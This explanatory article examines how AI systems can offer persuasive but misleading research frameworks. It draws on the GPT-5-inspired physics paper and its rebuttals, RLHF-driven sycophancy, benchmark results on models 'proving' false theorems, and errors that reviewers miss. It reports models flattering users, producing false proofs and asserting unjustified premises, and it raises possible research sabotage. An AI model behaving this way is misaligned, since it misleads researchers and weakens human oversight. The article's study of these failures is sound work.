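# Persuasive but misleading conceptual frameworks proposed by AI in fields without settled foundations

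## What is a conceptual framework, and why can some fields not check one?

A conceptual framework is a set of concepts and definitions that determines which questions a field asks and what would count as an answer. For instance, using Newton's concepts of mass, force and acceleration, physicists ask what changes a stone's motion instead of what keeps it moving after it leaves the hand, a question that had occupied scholars for centuries. Most scientists inherit their framework and seldom think about it, but researchers in unsettled fields have to find one. AI systems now take part in that search. For example, a physics journal has published a paper built on an idea from GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI.

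A framework is misleading if it directs research at the wrong question or the wrong quantity, even if every calculation within it is correct. AI systems can present such a framework in fluent prose and with sound mathematics. In a field that has not agreed on its basic concepts, readers may have no quick way to tell that it is misleading. This causes most concern in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because its researchers still disagree about basic terms and have begun to hand parts of their work to AI.

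### False statements, bad inferences and wrong concepts

Some research fails because it contains a false statement, as when a chemist reports that a substance melts at 80 °C and it melts at 90 °C. Other research fails because its conclusion does not follow, as when someone finds that two things rise together and concludes that one causes the other. A colleague can look for the first fault by repeating the measurement and for the second by checking each step of the argument. Research that uses the wrong concepts can pass both checks. Its measurements may be accurate and its reasoning valid, while the quantity it studies corresponds to nothing in the world, or to nothing that matters for the problem.

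The caloric theory of heat is a good example. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and many other chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The theory therefore predicts that mixing a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C will give water at 50 °C, which is very nearly correct. The prediction works because energy passes from the hot water to the cold without loss, as caloric was supposed to do. In 1824, Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to work out that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it runs, and physicists still accept that result.

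The caloric theory was still wrong. Friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, which should not happen if heat is a fluid that nobody can create. In the 1840s, James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to warm water by a given amount. Under the theory, it seemed natural to ask how much heat a body contains in total, but that question turned out to have no answer, even for a chemist who spent a career on it and made no arithmetic errors.

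Nguyen explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, that concepts determine which phenomena need explaining, what counts as evidence and how a field measures progress. His example is "intelligence", for which one collection lists about seventy definitions. One team judged the language model GPT-4 by the range of things it could do and concluded that it was an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, judged current systems by their planning and reasoning and rated them below a house cat. More test scores would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about which scores were relevant.

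Clear definitions would have shortened that quarrel, but they would not have shown who was studying the right thing. Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigor (clear and consistent terms) from epistemic rigor (the proofs, testable hypotheses and controlled experiments that establish whether a claim is true). Caloric had plenty of conceptual rigor, since everyone knew what the word meant.

### Fields before their first paradigm

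A field without settled foundations is usually called "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) uses "paradigm" for a past achievement, including its laws, applications and instruments, that a scientific community takes as the model for its further work. One function of a paradigm is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such shared model, and its researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success.

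Optics before Newton was in this state. One school thought light was particles given off by objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and another explained it using something the eye emitted. Each school emphasized the observations that its own theory explained best. Every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and much of what they wrote was about rival schools as much as about nature.

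Kuhn's fuller example is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group regarded attraction and the production of electricity by friction as the fundamental effects, and attributed repulsion to some sort of mechanical rebound. Chaff that flies to a rubbed glass rod will bounce off again, but almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention this, because the bounce did not seem to be an electrical effect. Researchers who use a poor framework can therefore fail to report observations that would count against it.

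The confusion ended with another idea that physicists have since given up, that electricity is a fluid. Some experimenters who believed this tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory and helped it win general acceptance, although the theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn concludes that a theory must seem better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but need not explain all the facts. He also quotes Francis Bacon, "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." The best argument for adopting a framework before anyone knows that it is right is that people who share an idea, even a mistaken one, do experiments that bear on one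 another.

In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn revised part of this view, accepting that the early schools had paradigms too. He held that as a field matures, it gains a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. On this later account, the members of an immature field may have plenty of theory but lack a reliable sign that they have solved something.

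Many alignment researchers call their own field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it is to have goals and beliefs and to act on them), notes in its wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often use the term for agent foundations and for alignment more generally. The entry adds that researchers broadly agree on which cluster of problems they want a paradigm for. Much of Dovetail's work therefore consists of removing confusions and finding definitions, the kind of output a language model can produce in quantity.

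The dissent concerns mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out how a neural network reaches its outputs by examining its internal parts. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that this subfield has had a paradigm from the start, because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most strongly activate a given neuron, as neuroscientists did with living brains around 1959, and they disable components to see what breaks. Sharkey doesn't claim that alignment as a whole has a paradigm, and he grants that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

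Sharkey also describes a paradigm with serious problems. Its basic object is the "feature", roughly a property of the input that the network represents, but no satisfactory definition of a feature exists. Researchers extract features with a method called sparse dictionary learning, which breaks the activity inside a network into a long list of components in the hope that each will have a single meaning. A list that is too short misses some features, while a longer one contains features that turn out not to be basic units. One reader replied to Sharkey that interpretability and alignment are at any rate "pre-good-relevant-paradigm", which is probably closer to what most people mean by the usual label.

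The essay *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* makes the same complaint using an analogy from physics. Imagine researchers who study a physical system without knowing any thermodynamics. They find a quantity that increases when the system gets warmer and also when two separate pockets of different gases mix. They conclude that it must be "polysemantic", the interpretability term for a component that responds to several unrelated things. A physicist would recognize a single quantity, entropy. The researchers' data are fine, but they lack the concept needed to interpret them. Whichever label one prefers for interpretability, Sharkey and his critics agree that its central concept is unsettled, which leaves room for a new framework.

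### Ground truth, crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Ground truth is an independent way to find out whether a claim is correct, such as an experiment, a proof or an observed outcome. How much of it researchers have depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike to place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing working code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether work meets them. A fuzzy task, such as recognizing the objects in a picture or deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

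Those two fuzzy tasks are very different to supervise. Nobody can write down an exact rule for what makes a patch of colour a bus, yet people who look at a photograph agree at once on whether there is a bus in it, and they are nearly always right. People may feel just as sure about the implications of a research paper and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are unrelated, because the mistakes tend to cancel, but adding reviewers with the same training helps little when they all learned the subject from the same books and fall for the same kind of argument.

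Judging a new framework is among the hardest research tasks to supervise, because a reviewer needs some concepts to assess others, and in a field without settled foundations the reviewer's own concepts are also in dispute.

Physicists agreed for decades on a mistaken idea about light, and it took an experiment to unsettle that agreement. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted it until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. The paper describes the aether as lacking supporting evidence, though physicists had some reason to assume it, since every other wave they knew travelled through something. Relativity required new ideas of space and time, one of the largest conceptual changes in science,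 but physicists could check it because it made predictions. A framework is uncheckable when nothing that anyone can observe or prove would be different if it were wrong, and a new or abstract framework need not have this problem.

Physics corrects its errors because researchers make many guesses, build on them and find out fairly soon which ones fail. Bowkis and colleagues think this works less well in psychology, where it is hard to verify a hypothesis with much confidence. Alignment has the further difficulty that the most important outcome is whether a powerful AI system does something seriously harmful once deployed. A decisive test of this can exist in principle, but nobody could responsibly run it, because it would mean letting the system try. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a network's internals, and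 judge what these imply about the system they care about. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues at the same institute, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

### How a misleading framework takes hold

The failure that these conditions make possible has four steps:

1. An AI system proposes a framework.
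2. Researchers find it attractive, perhaps because it turns a vague worry into equations and a number to improve.
3. No test refutes it in time. There may be no such test, or its result may come after people have already acted.
4. Later work builds on it. Students learn its terms, new experiments measure its quantities, and the results agree with one another partly because they share its assumptions.

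By then the framework is hard to give up. Anyone who doubts it also has to doubt every result others have stated in its terms, and the many consistent results look like confirmation to outsiders.

The proposal may be wrong for any of three reasons. The model may tend to say what its user seems to believe or want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It may have made an error that nobody detected. Or it may have set out to mislead, which is research sabotage. A researcher who reads the proposal may be unable to tell which reason applies, and the four steps are the same in each case.

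Mistaken frameworks do not always cause harm. Using caloric to predict the temperature of a mixture harmed nobody, and the idea of an electrical fluid led to the Leyden jar. Sometimes the choice between frameworks makes no practical difference. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consisted of two fluids rather than one, and electricians remained divided for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps continued to make good use of Franklin's theory.

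The harm a wrong framework does depends on how long it lasts and what people decide because of it. A long-lasting one mainly wastes work, such as the work spent on the question of how much heat a body contains, but a decision based on a wrong framework can do harm immediately. Bowkis and colleagues fear that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous AI system because of errors that nobody intended or caught. For that to happen, a mistaken measure of safety would only have to go undetected until the system was released.

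## What happened when GPT-5 supplied the central idea of a physics paper?

In late 2025 the journal *Physics Letters B* accepted *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), a paper by Stephen Hsu, a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University. The paper proposes a mathematical test for whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics is compatible with relativity. Hsu credits the idea for the test to GPT-5. Within days of his announcement, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued that the test detects the wrong property. Because physics has settled foundations, other specialists could examine both the test and the objection in detail.

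### From a comprehension check to a journal article

Hsu had spent months testing how well language models understood physics by asking them about his own articles, and he had not planned to write a paper with one. One of the articles, from 2014, dealt with modified versions of quantum mechanics. On his podcast, Manifold, he recounts asking GPT-5 to compare older work on the subject with treatments based on quantum field theory, which describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill all of space. GPT-5 summarized his article accurately, then offered, unasked, to sketch the problem in a formalism that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger had developed in the 1940s. Hsu accepted, and within seconds the model produced the published paper's central equation.

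Hsu developed the idea with a procedure he calls "generate-verify". One model writes a derivation. Hsu then tells a second model, or a fresh copy of the first, to act as a world-class theoretical physicist, check each equation and step of reasoning, and list every problem. He repeats the cycle to see whether the models agree. He treats agreement as a fairly good sign and continued disagreement as a bad one, but neither as proof. He relied mainly on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the last rounds of checking, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

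The procedure did expose some mistakes. The models once suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which Hsu did not know well. He had to study it before he could conclude that the suggestion was wrong, because altering quantum mechanics probably breaks the axioms behind those theorems. The verifying models had never settled on a verdict. Later a referee asked him to apply the new equation to a recent theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran. GPT-5 worked out the geometry correctly, according to Hsu's own check, while Gemini and Qwen-Max got it wrong and agreed with the correct answer only after several cycles. However, the verifier's instruction asked about equations and steps of reasoning, so the verifier could miss a test that had no errors in either but was the wrong test for the question.

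Hsu announced in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he thought his paper was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. Two OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Mark Chen, publicized it, and Hsu estimates that half a million people saw his post. But Hsu describes a smaller role for the models in the journal article's acknowledgements, where he writes that he used them primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work. He leaves the origin of the idea to a companion paper. One reader objected to this in the comments on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*.

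### Can quantum mechanics be nonlinear?

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system contains everything one can know about it, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes over time. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. This makes the theory linear, which means that if two states each evolve in an allowed way, so does any combination of them. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg asked whether this linearity is exact or only a very good approximation. He proposed nonlinear versions of the theory, in which the Hamiltonian depends on the state it acts on. A simple example is a Hamiltonian with a term of the form λ⟨O⟩O, where O is a measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its average value in the current state, and λ sets the strength of the effect. As the state changes, ⟨O⟩ changes, and so does the Hamiltonian.

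Relativity limits what such a theory can look like. If two events are spacelike separated, meaning that light could not travel from one to the other in time, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which came first, and the physics must not depend on the answer. Tomonaga and Schwinger built this requirement into their formalism. They divided spacetime into slices, each one possible "now", and wrote an equation for how the state changes when one pushes a slice slightly forward at a single point. The integrability condition requires that pushing the slice forward at x and then at y give the same state as doing y first. In ordinary quantum field theory, this condition holds because operators at spacelike-separated points commute (the order in which one applies them makes no difference), a property called microcausality.

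GPT-5's idea was to add a state-dependent term, N, to the Hamiltonian at each point and work out what the integrability condition then requires. If H is the ordinary part of the Hamiltonian and [A, B] stands for AB − BA, the answer is:

[H(x), N(y)] + [N(x), H(y)] + [N(x), N(y)] + iħ(δ<sub>y</sub>N(x) − δ<sub>x</sub>N(y)) = 0

The three brackets measure whether the order of operations matters, as in the ordinary theory. The last part is new and involves δ<sub>y</sub>N(x), the change in N at x when the slice is pushed forward at y. N changes because it depends on the state, which the push alters. If a theory doesn't satisfy this equation, its predictions depend on how one slices spacetime, which relativity forbids.

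### What the condition detects

Hsu's paper examines three nonlinear Hamiltonians. To check the condition, Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, paired each one with a linear Hamiltonian that has the same spatial structure, applied the condition to both, and compared the results. In the table, O and P are quantities measured at a point, and G is a factor that lets y influence x only if light could have travelled from y to x. Each expression is summed over all points.

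| Structure of the Hamiltonian | Linear version | Nonlinear version | Result under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point at a time | O(x) | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), Weinberg's type | Both pass |
| Two separate points | O(y)P(x) | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x) | Both fail |
| Two points, with a delay for light | G(x,y)O(y)P(x) | G(x,y)⟨O(y)⟩P(x), Kaplan and Rajendran's type | Both fail |

The paper's condition gives the same result for the linear and nonlinear versions in every row, so it does not test for nonlinearity. It sorts theories by locality, because Hamiltonians built from one point at a time pass and those that link separate points fail. In his essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim accepts that the mathematics is technically correct but objects that it has nothing to do with the problem the paper claims to solve, which is the kind of fault that makes a framework misleading.

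Hsu had noticed that Weinberg's type of nonlinear theory satisfies the condition. He adds in his paper that it does so only if microcausality holds, meaning that distant operators commute, and then argues that microcausality cannot be relied on in a nonlinear theory. In ordinary quantum mechanics, one fixed operator evolves every state and keeps distant operators commuting. In a nonlinear theory, the operator varies with the state, so Hsu saw no guarantee that distant operators would continue to commute. His general conclusion that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics violate the condition depends on this argument as well as on GPT-5's equation. Oppenheim calls the argument unwarranted.

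### Two particles and a distant measurement

The established objection to nonlinear quantum mechanics depends on entanglement and measurement, neither of which appears in the integrability condition. Nicolas Gisin published the objection in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski in 1991, about 35 years before Hsu's paper.

Oppenheim illustrates it with two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold one particle of a pair in the singlet state. The two spins are always opposite, but neither has a definite direction until someone measures it. Z is the spin of Bob's particle along the vertical axis, +1 for up and −1 for down, and his Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z. Before any measurement, the average ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so the Hamiltonian is zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's must point down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian becomes −λZ. Alice has changed the rule that governs Bob's particle,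 instantly and from any distance, even though her operator commutes with Z.

That measurement would not let Alice send a message, because a spin that points exactly down does not visibly move under −λZ. She can send one by measuring along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical. Bob's particle then points one way along that axis or the opposite way, with equal probability. The Hamiltonian rotates his spin about the vertical axis, clockwise or counterclockwise depending on the sign of ⟨Z⟩. The two possible spins point in opposite directions and rotate in opposite senses, so both swing towards the same side. If Bob repeats this with many pairs, he finds a surplus of spins on that side. If Alice measures along the vertical axis, or does nothing, he finds no surplus. Bob can therefore learn what Alice chose before a light signal could have reached him.

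In ordinary quantum mechanics, Bob could not tell these cases apart, because his results depend only on an average over the states his particle might be in, which physicists call the density matrix. In a nonlinear theory, his results also depend on which states went into the average, so the density matrix is no longer enough to predict them. Oppenheim considers this a deeper problem than the signalling.

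None of this was hard to find, since Hsu's paper cites both Gisin and Polchinski and describes them as having reached the same conclusion in a simpler setting. A reader would see the right references, but the paper's argument works by a different mechanism from Gisin's and Polchinski's.

### What other models found

Even Oppenheim did not see the problem at first. In the first version of his essay, he wrote that he had no reason to think the paper wrong, but called it unnecessary because physicists had known the answer for decades. On 7 December 2025 he added that the test also pointed in the wrong direction, and his technical manuscript is dated two days later. He remarks that the criterion seems reasonable until it is examined closely.

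He also asked language models to review the paper, and his essay and manuscript describe the results slightly differently. In the essay, Gemini 3.0 praised the paper as a breakthrough, then reversed its opinion when he pointed out the earlier work. GPT-5.1 flagged that the paper made no new contribution, but no model noticed that the criterion failed to address the theories under discussion. The manuscript omits GPT-5.1's remark about novelty. It reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the error until he prompted them explicitly. GPT-5.1 then responded that his challenge "was exactly the right one".

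The two accounts are compatible, because repeating old results and testing the wrong property are separate problems, and GPT-5.1 identified only the repetition. Oppenheim doesn't report his prompts or the number of attempts, so this was an informal trial of the models available in late 2025. He attributes their behaviour partly to sycophancy.

### Replies and later exchanges

Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's essay. He pointed out that the Kaplan-Rajendran theory fails the new condition, although its designers believe it escapes the Gisin-Polchinski problem. He suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He granted that the older results make nonlinearity very hard to accommodate, but he thought the question deserved a closer look using field theory, since researchers continue to propose nonlinear theories and impossibility is notoriously hard to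 prove in physics. In the Manifold podcast episode released on 18 December 2025, he called the condition necessary but not sufficient.

This is a reasonable defence of the equation. A theory can pass a necessary test and still fail for another reason, as Weinberg's does. But the defence does not support the paper's broader claim that nonlinearity itself leads to a violation. The Kaplan-Rajendran theory is also a disputed case. Its designers hope to avoid Gisin's objection by dropping the usual assumption that a measurement collapses the state, but Oppenheim holds that the objection still applies.

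Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, gave a more mixed verdict in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He called the central idea neat and wrote that he would be quite impressed if one of his graduate students had produced it. He agreed with Oppenheim that the condition detects nonlocality, but he distinguished two ways a Hamiltonian can be nonlocal. The operator itself may involve separate points, or the operator may be local while the average that multiplies it depends on distant points. In the first case, the brackets in GPT-5's equation are nonzero. In the second, which includes the Kaplan-Rajendran theory, the brackets vanish but the new δN terms do not. A theory of the second kind does not obviously break any physical principle, so Kajuri thinks a test that detects it could be useful.

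Kajuri also raised a problem that Oppenheim had not. In 1999 Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that in more than two spacetime dimensions, even the simplest quantum field does not in general evolve unitarily between arbitrary slices. Unitary evolution preserves total probability, as quantum mechanics requires. The Tomonaga-Schwinger equation may therefore not be well defined, which would put every result in the paper in doubt. GPT-5 had not connected this work, which has more than a hundred citations, with the problem. Hsu replied to Kajuri that the Torre-Varadarajan result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas the new condition concerns tiny pushes to a slice at two points and could fail independently. Kajuri had left open whether some version of the approach survives.

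The most detailed rebuttal came in February 2026 from Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest who has worked on nonlinear quantum theories for decades. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, Diósi (2026) calls Hsu's central claim incorrect and gives a short proof. Pushing the slice forward at y changes the average ⟨O(x)⟩ by an amount proportional to the average of [H(y), O(x)], which is zero when x and y are spacelike separated. A local nonlinear term therefore still satisfies the condition. He argues that microcausality also holds, because once the starting state is fixed, an ordinary unitary operator carries it forward, and distant operators that commute at the start continue to commute. In September, he extended this argument to a broad class of nonlinear theories and worked through examples in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures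 survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026).

Diósi also identifies where Hsu's intuition may have gone wrong. Hsu had argued, based on his 2014 article, that nonlinearity instantly entangles distant regions that were not entangled before. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that article was nonlocal, and that local nonlinearity creates no entanglement. Gisin's argument requires particles that are already entangled and a measurement that collapses their state.

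Diósi and Oppenheim describe the fault somewhat differently. Oppenheim holds that Weinberg's theory violates relativity, so a test that the theory passes has given the wrong result. Diósi holds that the theory's equation is consistent with relativity and that faster-than-light influence enters only through measurement, which would make the test's result correct for the equation itself. They agree that Hsu's argument about microcausality fails and that the microcausality condition cannot detect the faster-than-light signalling.

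*Physics Letters B* does not appear to have issued a correction. Hsu does not appear to have published a reply to Diósi, though Diósi thanks him for a helpful correspondence. According to the notes for Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, Hsu, Kajuri and Oppenheim recorded a discussion of AI and theoretical physics. Hsu's February 2026 magazine article, *How useful is AI for research?*, defended generate-verify. In it, he warned that the more dangerous failure is "an incorrect conceptual leap that is written persuasively". His examples were false leads he had caught himself, and he did not mention the dispute over his paper.

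### Why the error came to light

Oppenheim could expose the problem quickly because physicists already had a theory with a known fault. Gisin and Polchinski had shown that Weinberg's version of quantum mechanics permits faster-than-light signals, so anyone could apply the new test to it and see that the test failed to detect the fault. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such established theorem. If an AI system proposed a test for whether another system's goals are safe, researchers would have no agreed example of a powerful system with unsafe goals to try it on.

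The older theorem did not settle the question, but physicists could use it to identify which assumption a nonlinear theory without faster-than-light signals would have to change. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, propose a nonlinear theory of gravity in which a distant measurement changes the local state only after light could have arrived from it. They argue that their theory allows no faster-than-light signals.

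Publicity also helped expose the fault. The journal's review, several language models and an author with more than three decades of experience had all missed it. The specialists who found it looked closely at a paper that Hsu had announced as the first of its kind. A similar error in a paper that nobody advertised might have stood for much longer. Because publicity affects which errors are found, this case cannot show how often ideas from AI systems fail in this way, or whether they do so more often than ideas from people.

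## Why would an AI offer a framework that appeals to researchers but is wrong?

A model can propose an appealing but wrong framework without trying to mislead anyone, either because its training rewarded agreement or because it made an error that the people judging its work could not see. Both problems start with how developers use human approval to train language models. Nothing in the dispute over Hsu's paper suggests that GPT-5 was trying to mislead anyone.

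### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People grade or compare the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict what those people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how the reward model scores it, which is the only one of the three that enters the training.

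People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the reward model learns this preference. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a formal demonstration by Shapira and others that RLHF then amplifies sycophancy. Training makes a trait more common if answers with it tend to earn a higher reward, and endorsing the user's belief is one such trait.

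Raters' slight preference for agreeable answers can make a model much more agreeable. Suppose that raters who see two otherwise equal answers choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then typically maximizes the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e<sup>0.2/β</sup>. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal solution, but it moves the model in the same direction.

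Raters' preference for correct answers can counteract this tendency. If they pick the correct answer over an incorrect one 90% of the time, the reward gap for being correct is about 2.2, eleven times the gap for being agreeable, and the model learns to contradict users who are wrong. In a field where raters cannot tell which answer is correct, they pick the correct one only about half the time, so the gap shrinks to nearly zero and no longer offsets the small preference for agreement.

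Suppose a researcher is convinced that AI systems become deceptive abruptly, as water freezes at 0 °C, and asks a model to develop the idea. A critical colleague would ask whether anyone has seen such an abrupt change. A sycophantic model instead supplies an order parameter (the quantity physicists use to tell one phase from another), an equation for the point at which the change occurs, and a list of experiments to measure it. The mathematics may all be sound, but the researcher has only received her own hunch in a more rigorous form, and she may mistake the added rigour for independent support. Flattery about a fact is fairly easy to catch because the user can look the fact up, but flattery is harder to recognise when it takes the form of several pages of definitions.

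### How phrasing changes the answer

To find out what provokes sycophancy, Dubois and colleagues wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements of the same claim or its negation. Some asserted the claim flatly, and others presented it as a belief or a firm conviction held by either "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on a 15-point scale for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

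Answers to the questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to the same claims put as statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Some of that gap was probably inevitable, because a bare question gives the model no opinion to agree with. It is harder to explain the differences among the statements this way. Sycophancy was higher for beliefs than for plain assertions, and highest for convictions. It was also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". A researcher who introduces a favourite idea with "I'm convinced that" is therefore using the wording that drew the most agreement.

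The most effective remedy was having a separate model rewrite the statement as a question and pass on only the question. Having the answering model rewrite the statement itself also helped, and both methods worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A researcher can do the same rewriting by hand, though it may help less with a framework than with a single claim. For example, the question "At what point do AI systems become deceptive?" still assumes that there is such a point.

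AISI's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* lists the study's limits: the prompts were synthetic, each exchange was one message and one answer, and the topics had no clear factual answer. The lack of clear answers makes the study more relevant to unsettled fields than a quiz with known answers would be. But the topics were hobbies, relationships and health, which are far from research, and the scores depended heavily on which model did the grading.

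### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because researchers can ask a model to prove something they know to be false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) applies this test to 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model altered each problem to make a plausible false claim, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the results. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon drawn through six given points. In the altered version, the task is to prove the false claim that the difference is 40.

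GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested but still produced "proofs" of 29% of the false claims. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst, at 70%. Some of these failures may have been ordinary mistakes on problems too hard for the model, so Petrov and colleagues also checked whether each model could solve the original problems. On the competition problems that require a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 48% of cases where it had failed on the original and in 22% of cases where it had solved the original. The second figure is the better measure of sycophancy, since the model had shown that it could do the mathematics.

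Petrov and colleagues also tested how models treat false claims attributed to them. They asked each model for a new theorem, secretly replaced its reply with a false one, and then asked for a proof. The models accepted false theorems even more often when the theorems appeared to be their own, by up to 16 percentage points. A researcher who asks a model to defend its own earlier proposal should therefore expect little resistance. Telling models to check a claim before proving it made them accept false theorems less often, by 34 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1, but no remedy the researchers tried eliminated the problem.

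Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT extended the test to current research in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They altered results from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026 to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the claim as false or reported that it had no proof. The table compares the models' scores on this test with their scores on real research questions with definite answers.

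| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False claims it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to prove about 95% of the false statements, although it could answer more than half of the research questions. The models had no web search, which a working mathematician would have used, and newer models may do better. The test is only indirect evidence about frameworks, because a misleading framework may contain no false statements. But in both cases, the model has to challenge an assumption in the user's request to be of any use.

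### Errors that reviewers miss

Even a model that never flattered anyone would make mistakes, and training on approval affects which ones remain. Suppose that 100 research drafts contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next 100 drafts will contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones. The total has halved, from 20 to 10, but the reviewers, who found ten errors the first time, now find about two and conclude that errors have fallen by four fifths. Bowkis and colleagues call this effect optimization pressure and expect it to concentrate an AI system's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

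*First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which records a test of AI systems on research-level mathematics, describes two rejected solutions that failed in different ways. One tried to prove a false statement, rambled, and contained sentences that the referees could not parse. The other was clear and covered the easy parts at length, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that did not support the claim. The expert referees rejected both. A less expert rater would still have rejected the incoherent solution but might well have approved the clear one, and training on that rater's judgements would make clear but flawed solutions more common.

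The missing step can be as short as a sentence. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines eight proofs written by AI systems and finds in every one a premise that the argument needed but did not justify. One proof concerned two random fields from mathematical physics, one with interactions and one without. The model wrote that the two are equivalent, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both, and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false, and the mathematician Martin Hairer had already identified it as the point where the model's solution failed. Everything after it followed correctly. Other proofs applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, or assumed what they were supposed to prove.

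Eight proofs are a small sample, and some were repeated attempts at the same problem, but the audit shows how an error of this kind goes unnoticed. A reader who checks each step against the one before it will find nothing wrong, and the phrase "a fundamental result" discourages the reader from checking the first step. The author's separate procedure for detecting unjustified premises missed one proof because its premise was implicit, with no such phrase to mark it. A framework's founding assumption is often implicit too.

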